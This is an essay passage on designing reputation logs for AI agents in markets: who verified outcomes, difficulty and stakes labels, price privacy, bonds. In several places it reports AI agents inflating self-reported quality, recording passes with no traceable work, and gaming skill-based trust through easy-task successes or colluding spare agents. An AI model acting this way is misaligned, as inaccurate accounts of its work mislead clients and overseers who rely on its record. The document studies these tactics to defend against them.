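An agent that succeeds today and fails tomorrow has still kept a commitment to do the job once, so the 77% figure doesn't mean that 77% of the passes were fake. Instability, the main cause of rejection on Terminal-Bench, is a reason not to expect the next job to go as well. Passes with no traceable work behind them are more worrying in a log. On the first benchmark, these made up 1 of Opus 5's 22 recorded passes and 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.

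Choosing agents by the quality they report can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality enough to claim the highest scores. Always choosing the agent with the highest claimed score produced an average quality of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true score.

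This result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the system could only pick an exaggerator. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in ten of 36 variations, mostly where exaggeration was common and large. Prakash also tried the idea on real models, using ten tasks and three versions of Claude. The version told to give very short answers claimed to be the best. Trusting the claims gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice, which is a small difference on so few tasks. One of the three models also served as the judge. The experiments show that self-reported scores can do more harm than having no scores, but not how often they do.

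AI developers' voluntary safety commitments can raise the same problem for whole companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. A company that writes its own threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether its model passed is scoring itself. It may well be right about the model, but its claim to have kept the commitment is much better evidence if an outside evaluator could have reached the opposite verdict and published it.

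### Recording who judged

A log could show who decided each outcome without revealing the price. Prakash's proposed format has a field for this, with the values unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified and human-verified. An observer could then ignore self-verified entries or give them little weight.

The label becomes more useful if an auditor rechecks a random sample of the "kept" verdicts from each kind of judge. For the agent with a true rate of 60% and a recorded rate of 96%, 36 of every 96 "kept" entries are false, so a check of 40 would turn up about 15 false entries. The auditor would need to see the terms of those 40 jobs but wouldn't have to publish them. The check works only if the auditor can recognize the breaches, which vague wording may prevent.

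The owner with two wallets is a hard case for this remedy. If a person uses the second wallet to approve the work, "human-verified" is literally true. The label has to include how the judge was chosen as well as the type of judge. For example, a platform could draw the judge at random from a pool after the agent submits its work, and record this in the log. An owner could still put friends in the pool, but would need many of them to be confident of drawing one.

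Honest judges don't prevent every kind of gaming. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that estimate an agent's ability at one skill partly from its record at related skills. An agent with a perfect record at an easy skill could be chosen for work requiring a skill in which it had no record. In one test, the system chose the best agent for each skill before this attack, but had a shortfall of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 after it. Verifying the agent's successes at the easy skill doesn't help, because they can be genuine. Xia and Wang found that ignoring related skills until an agent has some direct experience limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. The log therefore needs to include the kind of work the judge approved.

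### Fixing the test in advance

If the agent and its client agree on a test before the work starts, neither can change the standard for success afterwards. They can prove that they fixed the test in advance, without publishing it, by putting its *hash* in the log before the job. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code. They should add a long random number to the text first, because otherwise a competitor could guess the wording and try different prices until one produced the same code. Observers need only the label "test fixed in advance", and an auditor can check it if there is a dispute.

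Some work has no obvious test. A company that hires an agent to find out why sales have fallen can't specify the right answer beforehand. If only commitments with fixed tests count in the log, the agent may agree to deliver something like a ten-page report with five charts, which is easy to check but may not explain the fall in sales. The parties can instead name an independent judge in advance, along with the question the judge will answer. The verdict will still depend on the judge's opinion, but the agent can't choose a more favorable judge or question after seeing how the work turned out.

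Fixing a precise test in advance protects the client from a change in the standard, but the test can still be a poor one. Prakash's example contract requires a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including revenue figures. A summary could meet both conditions and leave out that the company is about to run out of cash.

### "Unverifiable" as a third outcome

In a binary record, every outcome counts as "kept" or "broken", even when nobody knows which it was. A third entry, "unverifiable", would remove the assumption that inflated the 60% agent's record to 96%. Suppose the agent can prove 45 of the 60 commitments it kept, and clients can prove 4 of the 40 it broke. The log would show 45 kept, 4 broken and 51 unverifiable. An observer would then know that the true rate was between 45% and 96%. That range is wide, but it includes the true rate of 60%.

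Agents will adapt to how observers treat the third outcome. If observers ignore unverifiable entries, an agent that expects to fail has a reason to lose the evidence. The 60% agent could aim for a record of 60 kept, none broken and 40 unverifiable, which would be perfect on everything anyone could check. If observers treat unverifiable entries as broken, honest agents will avoid research, advice and other work that is hard to check, and a spiteful client could damage an agent's record just by refusing to answer.

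Existing designs treat unconfirmed outcomes differently. Sediqin and colleagues count a pass as untrusted if they can't rerun the grading code. In AgentValve, both positive and neutral feedback free up the trust behind a payment, and only negative feedback uses it up. Sediqin and colleagues' stricter rule makes sense for an evaluator deciding which results to rely on, but it would be harsh on a working agent that can't control whether its client responds.

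A fairer log would record why an outcome was unverifiable. It could give reasons such as "the client didn't respond", "the test couldn't run" or "the agent supplied no evidence" without revealing the price, and only the last clearly counts against the agent. Observers could also compare an agent's share of unverifiable outcomes with the usual share for the same kind of work. If 10% of bookkeeping outcomes are normally unverifiable and one agent's share is 40%, a client should ask why.

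The third entry should also be separate from "partly kept". Ederer and Stremitzer found that when people could break a promise by degrees instead of all or nothing, they were more likely to keep it at least in part but less likely to keep it in full. If half a job could earn the neutral entry, some agents would probably stop halfway. When a client can show that half the work is missing, the outcome is verifiable and should be logged as "broken", unless the client agreed to the reduction beforehand.

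## Labels for difficulty

Even if an independent judge confirms every "kept" in a log, an observer can't tell whether the agent ran an errand or moved a payroll. A difficulty label would help, and it can leave out almost all of the commitment's terms. To interpret an outcome, the observer needs to know how often reliable agents keep commitments of that kind and how often unreliable agents do. If both rates are the same for moving a payroll and translating a patent, the two jobs can share a label. An observer judging general reliability doesn't need to know which job the agent did, though someone looking for a translator would also want to know the type of work.

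Few markets could measure both numbers for every job, so it matters how coarse the label can be.

### What a hard task is worth in easy ones

In the running example, reliable agents keep 90% of hard commitments and 99% of easy ones, while unreliable agents keep 50% and 97%. The earlier comparison of one kept hard commitment with 29 kept easy ones counted only successes. Before the work starts, nobody knows how it will end, so a fairer comparison averages over both outcomes. Statisticians call this average the *relative entropy*. It is the evidence of reliability that one task yields, on average, when the agent really is reliable:

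average evidence = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p and q are the shares of such tasks that reliable and unreliable agents complete, respectively. Each logarithm is of a likelihood ratio, so an observer can add the evidence from independent tasks instead of multiplying the ratios.

For a reliable agent, a hard task yields an average of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 units of evidence. An easy one yields 0.99 × 0.0204 − 0.01 × 1.099, or about 0.009, so one hard task provides as much evidence as about 40 easy ones. Multiplying the odds by 100 takes 4.6 units, which a reliable agent would accumulate from about 13 hard tasks or 500 easy ones. If the agent is unreliable, a hard task provides about 39 times as much evidence against it as an easy one.

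Harder tasks aren't always more informative. If reliable agents keep 2% of very ambitious promises and unreliable agents keep 1%, each promise yields only 0.004 units, less than half as much as an errand. A promise that a coin will land heads fails half the time and yields nothing, because skill makes no difference. The observer wants to know how well a task separates reliable agents from unreliable ones. Difficulty is a reasonable stand-in for this in ordinary paid work, which competent agents usually finish, but not in very ambitious tasks or ones decided by luck.

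### Two bands or more?

To see what a coarse label loses, add two intermediate kinds of task to the example.

| Kind of task | Reliable agents keep | Unreliable agents keep | Average evidence per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 0.009 |
| Fairly easy | 97% | 85% | 0.080 |
| Fairly hard | 94% | 70% | 0.181 |
| Hard | 90% | 50% | 0.368 |

If every agent gets a random, equal mix of the four kinds of task, a log that labels each kind yields an average of 0.159 units of evidence per task. A log with three bands, which merges the two easiest kinds, yields 0.158. A log with two bands, each covering two kinds, yields 0.154, and a log with no labels yields 0.139. Two bands give 96% of the available evidence, compared with 87% for no labels, and a third band adds only about three percentage points.

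Difficulty labels are much more useful when agents choose their work. Without labels, a perfect record is evidence that an agent is unreliable if reliable agents do only the hard tasks and unreliable agents only the easy ones. If labels sort tasks into two bands, an unreliable agent must do at least fairly hard work to build a record in the upper band. Twenty kept commitments in that band multiply the odds that an agent is reliable by about 152, even if reliable agents take only the hardest jobs in it.

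But an observer who assumed that everyone in the upper band did the same mix of tasks would multiply the odds by about 5,200, which is far too much. In the lower band, if unreliable agents take the easy tasks and reliable agents take the fairly easy ones, both keep 97% of their commitments and the record doesn't distinguish them. A third band helps mainly by leaving agents less room to choose the easiest work within a band. These figures come from an invented market, but a platform could repeat the calculation with its own failure rates.

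### Where the label could come from

A platform could get a difficulty label from other agents' results, the client, an independent grader or a statistical model.

| Source | Who could corrupt it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' failure rates | An owner whose spare agents fail on purpose | How much work rivals do, if there are few of them |
| The client's estimate before the work | The agent's owner posing as a client, or a friendly client | The risk that the price had to cover |
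| An independent grader | A grader who wants more business from the agent | All the terms, but only to the grader |
| A model of difficulty and ability | An owner whose spare agents fail at one kind of work and succeed at others | Who does which kinds of work, if the platform publishes the data behind it |

Failure rates are easy to collect, but they can misrepresent difficulty when agents of different ability attempt different tasks. In the four-way example, 10% of attempts at the hard tasks fail if only reliable agents attempt them, while 15% of attempts at the fairly easy tasks fail if only unreliable agents attempt those. A platform that ranked tasks by failure rate would then label the fairly easy tasks as harder. Assigning some tasks at random would fix this, because agents of every ability would attempt every kind of task.

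An owner could also make an errand look hard. If agents have failed at it 3 times in 100 attempts, 20 deliberate failures by the owner's spare agents raise the failure rate from 3% to 19%, and the owner's main agent gets credit for difficult work. Exact counts can also expose honest firms' activity to their rivals. If only two firms move payrolls, each can subtract its own jobs and failures from the published totals and learn how busy the other is. The platform can avoid most of both problems by publishing a band instead of exact counts, and only after several firms have contributed.

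A client can estimate the difficulty of an unusual job that has no history. It should do this before the work starts, because a client whose payroll move has just failed may insist that the job was easy. One success at a job labeled hard is little evidence that the label was dishonest. Difficulty refers to a typical agent, and the client may have hired an excellent one that it rightly expected to succeed. But if a client calls all its jobs hard and agents of every kind complete them, the platform can start ignoring that client's labels.

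An independent grader can read the contract in confidence and publish only "low", "medium" or "high". For verifiers who judge finished work, Chishti and colleagues suggest random assignment to prevent collusion and a record of each verifier's reliability, since honest experts can disagree. Both precautions suit difficulty graders equally well. The client would still have to trust the grader to keep the price confidential.

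### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Schools have a similar problem when pupils take different exams. *Item response theory* solves it by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils at the same time. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapt the method to forecasting. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

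ln(odds of success) = ability − difficulty

so an agent whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. The following invented agents split their work equally between two kinds of job.

| | Audits kept | Debugging kept | Data entry kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 80% | 95% | none attempted | 87.5% |
| Second agent | none attempted | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |

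The two agents look equally good on a binary record, but they differ on debugging, which both have done. The first agent's odds of success at debugging are 19 to 1 and the second's are 4 to 1, so the first's odds are 4.75 times as high. Under the Rasch model, this ratio is the same for every kind of task. The first agent's odds on audits are 4 to 1, so the second's should be 4 divided by 4.75, or about a 46% chance of keeping an audit commitment. By the same reasoning, the first agent would keep about 99% of data-entry commitments. The model can therefore compare the difficulty of audits and data entry even though no agent has done both.

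The constant ratio is a strong assumption, and the running example violates it because the reliable agents' odds are 9 times the unreliable agents' on hard tasks but only about 3 times on easy ones. The model that Merkle and colleagues use avoids this assumption by also estimating each question's *discrimination*, or how much ability affects the result. A coin toss would have a discrimination of zero. Discrimination would be a better basis for a label than difficulty alone if a platform has enough data to estimate it.

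Their model also lets difficulty change over time, since tomorrow's rain is easier to forecast than next week's. Commitments get easier in the same way: an agent that has nearly finished a report on Thursday risks little by promising it for Friday. The label should therefore describe the job as it stood when the agent made the promise.

Neither version fully solves the selection problem. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that an ordinary average score depends on which events a person chooses to forecast, and that joint estimation corrects for this only if the model captures the reasons for the choice. If an agent accepts an audit because it wrote the software, a model that doesn't account for this reason treats the job as an ordinary audit and overrates the agent. Merkle and colleagues had 1,593 forecasters but analyzed only the 241 who had answered nearly all of 133 questions, partly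 because the gaps in the full data were unlikely to be random. This made the comparison cleaner but limited it to unusually persistent people. Commitment logs can't be restricted in the same way, since hardly any agent will have attempted nearly every job.

### How a forecasting benchmark adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, which tests how well AI models predict real events, has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. An unadjusted ranking could easily reflect the questions more than the models. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the choice of question explained 85.2% of the variation in forecast scores, and the choice of model explained 0.5%. However, the experiment had only seven models, and the paper doesn't present the split as a general rule.

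ForecastBench starts from the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out, the benchmark then adjusts it:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two ways of measuring difficulty. The difficulty of a prediction-market question is the market's own Brier score. For questions that ForecastBench generates from data series such as inflation, a statistical model estimates difficulty by fitting one number to each question and one to each forecaster, much as item response theory does.

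Two forecasters each answered a market question about a different event, and both events happened. The first forecaster gave an 80% chance when the market gave 60%, and the second gave 95% when the market gave 98%. Their raw scores of 0.04 and 0.0025 favor the second forecaster, but subtracting difficulty changes the scores to −0.12 and +0.002, which favors the first. Someone who copies the market's price on the day the forecast is due gets exactly zero at this stage, so easy questions can't inflate the score.

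Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index*. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as 100 × (1 − the square root of the score). The index is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50%.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed 423,396 forecasts on market questions and found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.67. The adjustment subtracts the whole unit, so it gives the average forecaster too much credit on questions where the market's error is large. Someone free to choose questions could exploit this by picking those. The designers of a commitment log could make the same mistake if they measured difficulty by the failures of one reference agent whose weaknesses others don't share.

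The published index also changes when nothing about the forecaster has changed. ForecastBench's human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who made their forecasts in July 2024. By Dominus's calculation, they have beaten the market by 0.0173 ever since, yet their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 36.9%, and the formula adds that average back to everyone's score. A band that means "harder than most current jobs" would drift the same way, so each label should keep the standard that applied when the agent took the job.

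Comparisons also get weaker when forecasters share few questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems level with the superforecasters, but warned that extrapolating from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn. An agent market could similarly give old and new agents the same test jobs from time to time.

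Forecasts can also label difficulty before anyone knows the result. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) averages the forecasts of several AI systems and calls a question easy, medium or hard according to how uncertain the average is. It has a separate three-level label for how much the systems disagree. If they all give an event a 50% chance, the question is hard but doesn't separate one system from another. A platform could privately ask several agents how likely a typical agent is to complete a job, then publish only the difficulty label. It shouldn't ask the agents bidding for the job, who would all gain by calling it hard.

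### Separate records for separate skills

An agent can do hard work of one kind and be bad at another. Xia and Wang tested how much separate records for each skill would help, using the results of 14 AI agents on 168 tasks in phone, payment, music and other apps. The best single agent averaged 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 0.784, a gain of 0.041. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

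Difficulty labels and skill labels seem to work better together. When Xia and Wang split the first set into three difficulty levels and chose the best agent for each app within each level, the gains ranged from 0.059 to 0.089. Each level had fewer results per agent, though, so some of the increase could be noise.

Splitting a record by skill leaves less evidence about each one. A system can make up for this by borrowing evidence from other skills, but in Xia and Wang's simulations this helped only when agents had different strengths, direct evidence was scarce, and the skills were related. An overall score is good enough if agents are much alike, borrowing is unnecessary if there is plenty of direct evidence, and evidence from an unrelated skill is mostly noise. Under favorable conditions, with one result per agent and skill, borrowing reduced the average gap between the system's choice and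 the best possible choice from 0.176 to 0.107.

Borrowing is also what let an agent win work it couldn't do on the strength of a perfect record at an easy skill. The system estimated ability roughly like this, with related tasks counting a tenth as much as direct ones:

estimate = (direct successes + 0.1 × related successes) ÷ (direct tasks + 0.1 × related tasks)

An agent that has done one note-taking task perfectly and no phone tasks gets 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 100%, for phone tasks. The discount cancels out, so one easy success has the same effect as 24. Limiting how much easy work counts therefore doesn't help. Borrowing only between correlated skills doesn't help either, because note-taking and phone skills were correlated among the honest agents. The attack also distorted the platform's check on whether separate records were worthwhile. The apparent benefit fell from 0.19 to −0.06, which could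 have led the platform to go back to a single score.

Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct evidence stops this version of the attack, but an attacker can become eligible again by failing one phone task. The attacker then needed 64 note-taking successes to win the phone work, with an estimate of 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or 86%. After two failed phone tasks, 64 successes weren't enough.

It would also help to start every agent at a neutral estimate and adjust it as evidence comes in, as Chiu and colleagues do for new agents in their simulated job market. If the formula above started with the equivalent of one direct task at 50%, one note-taking success would raise the phone estimate only to about 55%. The attacker would need more than 40 such successes to pass a rival at 90%, so a limit on easy work would be effective again.

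*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) reports a much milder result for a system that passes reputation between agents according to the topic of each interaction. In a simulation of 50 agents in eight fields, attacks that included reputation laundering reduced the precision of the top five search results by at most four percentage points. This needn't conflict with Xia and Wang's finding, because they looked at what happens to a skill once an attacker has captured it, while Seliuchenko measured the quality of search results. An average over many searches can hide one captured skill.

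Separate records also spread work more widely. In Chiu and colleagues' market, increasing the number of task types from 1 to 64 cut the Gini coefficient from 0.70 to 0.24. The coefficient is 0 when all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. But narrow categories reduce privacy. A label like "Hard payroll transfer in Aarhus" may identify the client, and anyone who knows the client may be able to guess the price.

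### Why a coarser label can inform more

Coarse labels protect privacy by revealing less about each person. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that they can still leave observers better informed overall if grading is voluntary, because more people agree to be graded.

In their model, a seller knows its own quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Getting certified costs it a fixed amount, c. The certifier measures quality perfectly but chooses how much to publish. Buyers estimate the quality of every seller, including the uncertified ones, and a seller's payoff is that estimate minus any cost of certification.

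If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above some level x apply. Buyers then assume that an uncertified seller has the average quality of those below x, which is x/2. The seller at x gains x − x/2 from its certificate, and this must equal the cost c, so x = 2c. With a cost of 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and buyers know very little about everyone else.

Under a pass–fail scheme with a pass mark of 0.5, a seller that barely passes gets the same grade as the best, so buyers estimate its quality at 0.75 instead of 0.25. That gain of 0.5 is worth the cost, so half of all sellers apply. An "honors" scheme goes further by giving middling sellers a plain pass and publishing exact scores only for the best.

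| Cost of certification | Exact scores | Pass–fail | Honors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% apply, error 0.005 | 50% apply, error 0.021 | 80% apply, error 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 20% apply, error 0.043 | 50% apply, error 0.021 | 60% apply, error 0.011 |

*Error is the average squared gap between a seller's true quality and the buyers' estimate.*

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, in their model, publishing exact scores is never the most informative choice and either pass–fail or honors always is, as long as buyers have the same expectations about every seller. When certification is cheap, honors is the most informative, followed by exact scores and then pass–fail. When it is expensive, pass–fail is also more informative than exact scores.

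Real labels fit the theory reasonably well. Only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels did, although five is a small number and governments may have other reasons for wanting detail.

In the model, grades apply to sellers, whereas a difficulty label applies to a job, but the argument still holds if agents and clients can decide whether to have a job graded. An agent whose job was moderately hard might not have it graded if the log would show its exact difficulty. The case for coarse labels may even be stronger for jobs. Certification costs the same under every scheme in the model, while an exact difficulty score could harm the client more than a band would, because it reveals more about the price. But if the platform can grade every job without asking anyone, the participation argument no longer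 applies, and privacy is the main reason left for using bands.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also show when several grades can be better than two. If buyers already expect more from some sellers than from others, one pass mark won't suit every seller. A "medium" label might do nothing for an established agent but help a newcomer considerably, which is a reason to prefer three bands to two. The honors scheme is harder to adopt because it would publish exact figures for the most difficult jobs, which are likely to be the rarest and so the easiest for a competitor to recognize.

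## Labels for stakes that do not reveal prices

A difficulty label gives a rival only a vague idea of what a client paid. A label for stakes can reveal much more, because the amount an agent could steal is sometimes close to the price. When that amount is far from the price, as it often is, the stakes can be published in a log with little loss of privacy.

### Price, gain and loss

People use "value" for three amounts that can differ widely. The *price* is what the client pays. The *gain from breach* is how much better off the agent would be breaking the commitment than keeping it, leaving aside its reputation and any deposit. The *loss* is what a breach would cost the client. In these invented jobs, the software costs the agent $3,000 to write and the backup costs it $15 to store.

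| Job | Price | Gain from breach | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward $50,000 to a supplier | $5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Write software, with payment in advance | $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Write the same software, with payment on delivery | $4,000 | −$1,000 | A delay |
| Store the only backup of a company's customer records | $20 | $15 | Up to $1 million |

To judge an agent's honesty, an observer needs to know what the agent would gain from a breach. The agent that forwarded the money passed up $50,000, while the agent due to be paid on delivery had good reason to finish. The loss shows how much harm a breach would do and, less directly, how carefully the client probably checked the work. The price is a poor guide to both the gain and the loss. Both software jobs cost $4,000, but only one gave the agent a reason to cheat.

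A label for stakes need not reveal the price, which the log is supposed to hide. Marking the first job "$50,000 handled" reveals nothing about the $5 fee. The label threatens privacy mainly when clients pay in advance, because a rival that knows the usual profit margin could then calculate the price from the gain. If the margin is normally 25%, a gain of $3,000 suggests a price of $4,000.

A platform can often set an upper limit on the gain from the contract by adding up the money the client hands over before the agent delivers. Data is harder to value, because a stolen customer list is worth whatever a competitor would pay for it, and the client may not know that amount. The client does know roughly what a breach would cost it and, as with difficulty, should state this before the work starts.

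### Weighting each outcome by money

Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, uses its PAYDEX score to rate how promptly a business has paid its suppliers over the past two years. According to the company's *Sample Credit Report*, suppliers report the payments, the score accounts for stakes by giving larger invoices more weight, and a business that pays on time scores 80 out of 100.

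Suppose each prompt payment counts as 80 and each late one as 50, and a business pays nine $100 invoices promptly and one $9,100 invoice late. The plain average is 77, but the dollar-weighted average is about 53, so the business can't use small prompt payments to hide a large late one.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses much gentler weights in its Job Success Score. Before it changed the formula, a one-week $20 job typically counted as much as a one-week $1,000 job, according to Upwork's *Job size will now be factored into your JSS*. *Job Success Score insights*, a help article hosted on a Zendesk workshop site, gives the new weights as 1 for jobs that paid up to $250, 1.25 for those up to $1,000, and 1.5 for larger jobs. Upwork's current help page confirms that higher earnings count for more but doesn't list the bands.

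Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the basic formula as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. Under Upwork's weights, a freelancer who completes fifty $20 jobs and then fails a $50,000 one would score about 94%, compared with 96% if every job counted equally. Weighting each job by its dollar value would give −96%. Contract length can matter more than money, because every 90 days with a payment counts as an extra job, up to a maximum weight of eight. A small job that runs for two years can therefore count more than five times as much as a $50,000 job finished in a week.

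Even full dollar weighting does not change the score of a spotless record. Upwork told users, in an announcement that Magdalena G (2022) quoted on its forum, that freelancers could still reach 100% on large or small contracts. Similarly, a business that pays every bill on time scores 80 on PAYDEX whether the bills are for $100 or $100,000. Dun & Bradstreet therefore shows, beside the score, how many payment records fall in each size category and how much credit they involved (*D&B Business Credit Reports*).

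### What a weighted score gives away

A spotless weighted score reveals nothing about prices, because it stays at 100% after a contract of any size. The leak starts with the first breach. If the score is the value of kept contracts divided by the value of all contracts, then after another kept contract

new contract ÷ all earlier contracts = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − new score)

If the score rises from 0.960 to 0.968, the new contract is worth 0.008 ÷ 0.032, or a quarter of all the earlier contracts combined. A client who paid $10,000 for that contract then knows that the earlier ones totaled $40,000. If the score next rises to 0.970, the client can work out that somebody else paid about $3,333 for the next contract. The client can do the same for every later contract and, if they saved the old scores, for earlier ones back to the first breach.

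Rounding the score makes the new contract's price much harder to infer. If the log rounds to three decimal places, the new contract could be anywhere from 22% to 29% of the earlier total. If it rounds to whole percentages, the score goes from 96% to 97%, and the new contract could be anywhere from almost nothing to 80% of the earlier total. An observer choosing an agent loses very little, since few decisions depend on the difference between 96.0% and 96.4%.

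Rounding hides less when the record is short. PAYDEX can draw on up to 875 suppliers, according to Dun & Bradstreet's *What is the PAYDEX score?*, and one invoice among hundreds would usually barely move the score. But a score requires only three payment records from two suppliers. A supplier that provided two of those records could infer quite a lot about the third, and Dun & Bradstreet will sell the report to anyone.

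### Bands and price cuts

A log can instead put each contract in a broad price band. Suppose prices run from $1 to $10,000 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many contracts fall between $1 and $10 as between $1,000 and $10,000. With four tenfold bands, a 10% price cut shows up only if it crosses one of the three boundaries. It crosses the $1,000 boundary, for example, only if the old price was between $1,000 and about $1,111. On the logarithmic scale, a 10% cut is about 0.046 of a band's width, so the chance of crossing a boundary is 3 × 0.046 ÷ 4, or about 3.4%.

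| Width of each band | Number of bands | Chance that a 10% cut shows | Chance that a 30% cut shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | 2 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Tenfold | 4 | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Twofold | 14 | 14.9% | 50.3% |

Discounts on Danish concrete averaged roughly 30%, so twofold price bands would have exposed about half of them. Tenfold bands would have hidden most of them while still separating a $50 errand from a $5,000 job. But with bands that wide, an agent can go from a $1,100 contract to a $9,000 one without any change in its label.

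Real prices aren't evenly spread. If every payroll move costs about $1,050 and a boundary lies at $1,000, a 10% cut will always change the label. Round numbers make bad boundaries because prices cluster around them. A platform that knows the prices can put the boundary in a gap instead, perhaps at $3,000 if hardly any jobs cost close to that.

If every contract is for the same amount of work, a rival can also work out the price per unit from the total, or estimate it closely from a narrow band. When the amount varies, even the exact total doesn't let a rival tell a discount from a smaller job, because a $9,000 contract could be 100 hours at $90 or 90 hours at $100.

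The European Commission warns in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that members of a very tight and stable oligopoly may not need to know who cut the price, because they can all retaliate if they learn that somebody did. An unexpected entry in a lower band could therefore be enough to prompt retaliation, even if it doesn't name the seller.

### Batching and delay

A log update can also cover several contracts at once. Suppose one update adds ten kept contracts and raises a value-weighted score from 0.960 to 0.980. By the formula above, their combined value equals that of all earlier contracts, but an observer can't tell how it is divided among the ten. If the ten were equal in value, a 10% discount on one would change the batch total by only 1%.

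Batching doesn't hide the price if all ten contracts were for the same job at the same price, because the average equals that price. It also hides little if one client bought nine of the ten, since that client can subtract its own prices and work out the tenth. The Danish concrete figures were averages and about three months old, yet prices rose after publication. The figures covered a standard product and identified each plant, so averaging did little to hide what a particular seller charged.

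The European Commission's guidelines treat aggregated data as less risky when it is hard to trace to particular firms. Aggregation is difficult for a commitment log, which is useless unless it describes one agent, so a log has to rely more on wide bands and delay. The guidelines suggest that information may count as historical when it is several times older than the average contract or pricing cycle. In past cases, the Commission accepted data on individual firms that was more than a year old. It still judges each market separately, and the guidelines cite a case in which a court found past auction results highly relevant to competitors.

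A delay of a month may be long enough for agents that take hour-long jobs. But for payroll contracts that clients renew every year, a delay of several times the contract length would be several years, and by then the agent may be running on entirely different software.

Delay also gives cheats more time. *Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, describes eBay sellers who traded honestly for a while and then, before the first complaints appeared, took payment for many goods they never sent. So a log should probably publish "kept" or "broken" at once and delay only the stakes label. Upwork similarly shows freelancers the outcome of a job shortly after it closes, but the client's score and comments may take 14 days to appear.

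### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it breaks a commitment. A large bond can make the record less informative about honesty, so the bond's size may be a poor label for stakes, even though it is money the agent could lose.

Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 from a breach. If the agent would forfeit a $1,200 bond, even a dishonest agent would keep the commitment, so keeping it is no evidence of honesty. Keeping it is some evidence of honesty if the bond is only $200, because the agent could still have gained $800 by breaching. An observer interested in honesty therefore needs a label that shows which band the gain minus the bond falls in.

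The size of a bond may also reflect how far the platform trusts the agent. Chishti and colleagues propose that an agent with little strong evidence behind it should post more collateral than a proven one. If such a scheme required 40% of the job's price from a newcomer and 10% from an established agent, a $1,000 bond could mean a $2,500 job or a $10,000 one. This hides the price a little, but it also makes the bond a worse label for stakes.

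Bonds are better for protecting the current client, but a bond large enough to deter a breach may be too small to cover the client's loss. In the backup example, a $100 bond is far more than the agent could gain from a breach, but it would cover almost none of a $1 million loss. The client should compare the bond with its own potential loss and check that it would receive the money.

Standard bond sizes such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000 hide the exact price, as bands do, whereas a bond set at a fixed percentage of the price reveals it. An agent could also keep one large deposit with the platform to cover all its open jobs. The log would then show only that a job was covered, provided the platform sets aside part of the deposit for each job, as Trunits does with its units. Post and colleagues use such a deposit for newcomers who have no friends to vouch for them. The operator holds the newcomer's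 money and lets the newcomer trade up to that amount, so the newcomer can't steal more than it would forfeit.

### Bigger than anything before

A new client often wants to know how its job compares with the largest one the agent has handled. Dun & Bradstreet's reports allow this comparison for credit by listing the highest amount a business has received. Listing the amount in an agent's log would reveal somebody's price, but the log could mark a contract "largest so far" without giving a figure.

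A "largest so far" label hides price cuts. If an agent repeats a job at a discount, the new contract is smaller than the old one and gets no mark, however large the discount. Price increases are easier to see. If several sellers of a standard job try to raise prices by 10% together, each seller that goes along will soon have an entry marked "largest so far", while any seller that holds out won't. Marking only contracts at least twice as large as any before would remove that clue. Publishing exact ratios would be a mistake, because anyone who knew one price could calculate the rest.

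It's better still to make the comparison in private, so that rivals see nothing. The client tells the platform how big its job is, and the platform tells the client whether the agent has kept a commitment of that size, counting any jobs still open.

Bazaar, a design by Post and colleagues, works roughly this way. The operator bases a limit on the value of successful past trades that link the buyer and seller, directly or through other people, and flags any sale above that limit. The buyer doesn't have to see the trades behind it. The limit is meant to stop sellers like one in their data, who made more from two expensive frauds than from hundreds of honest sales.

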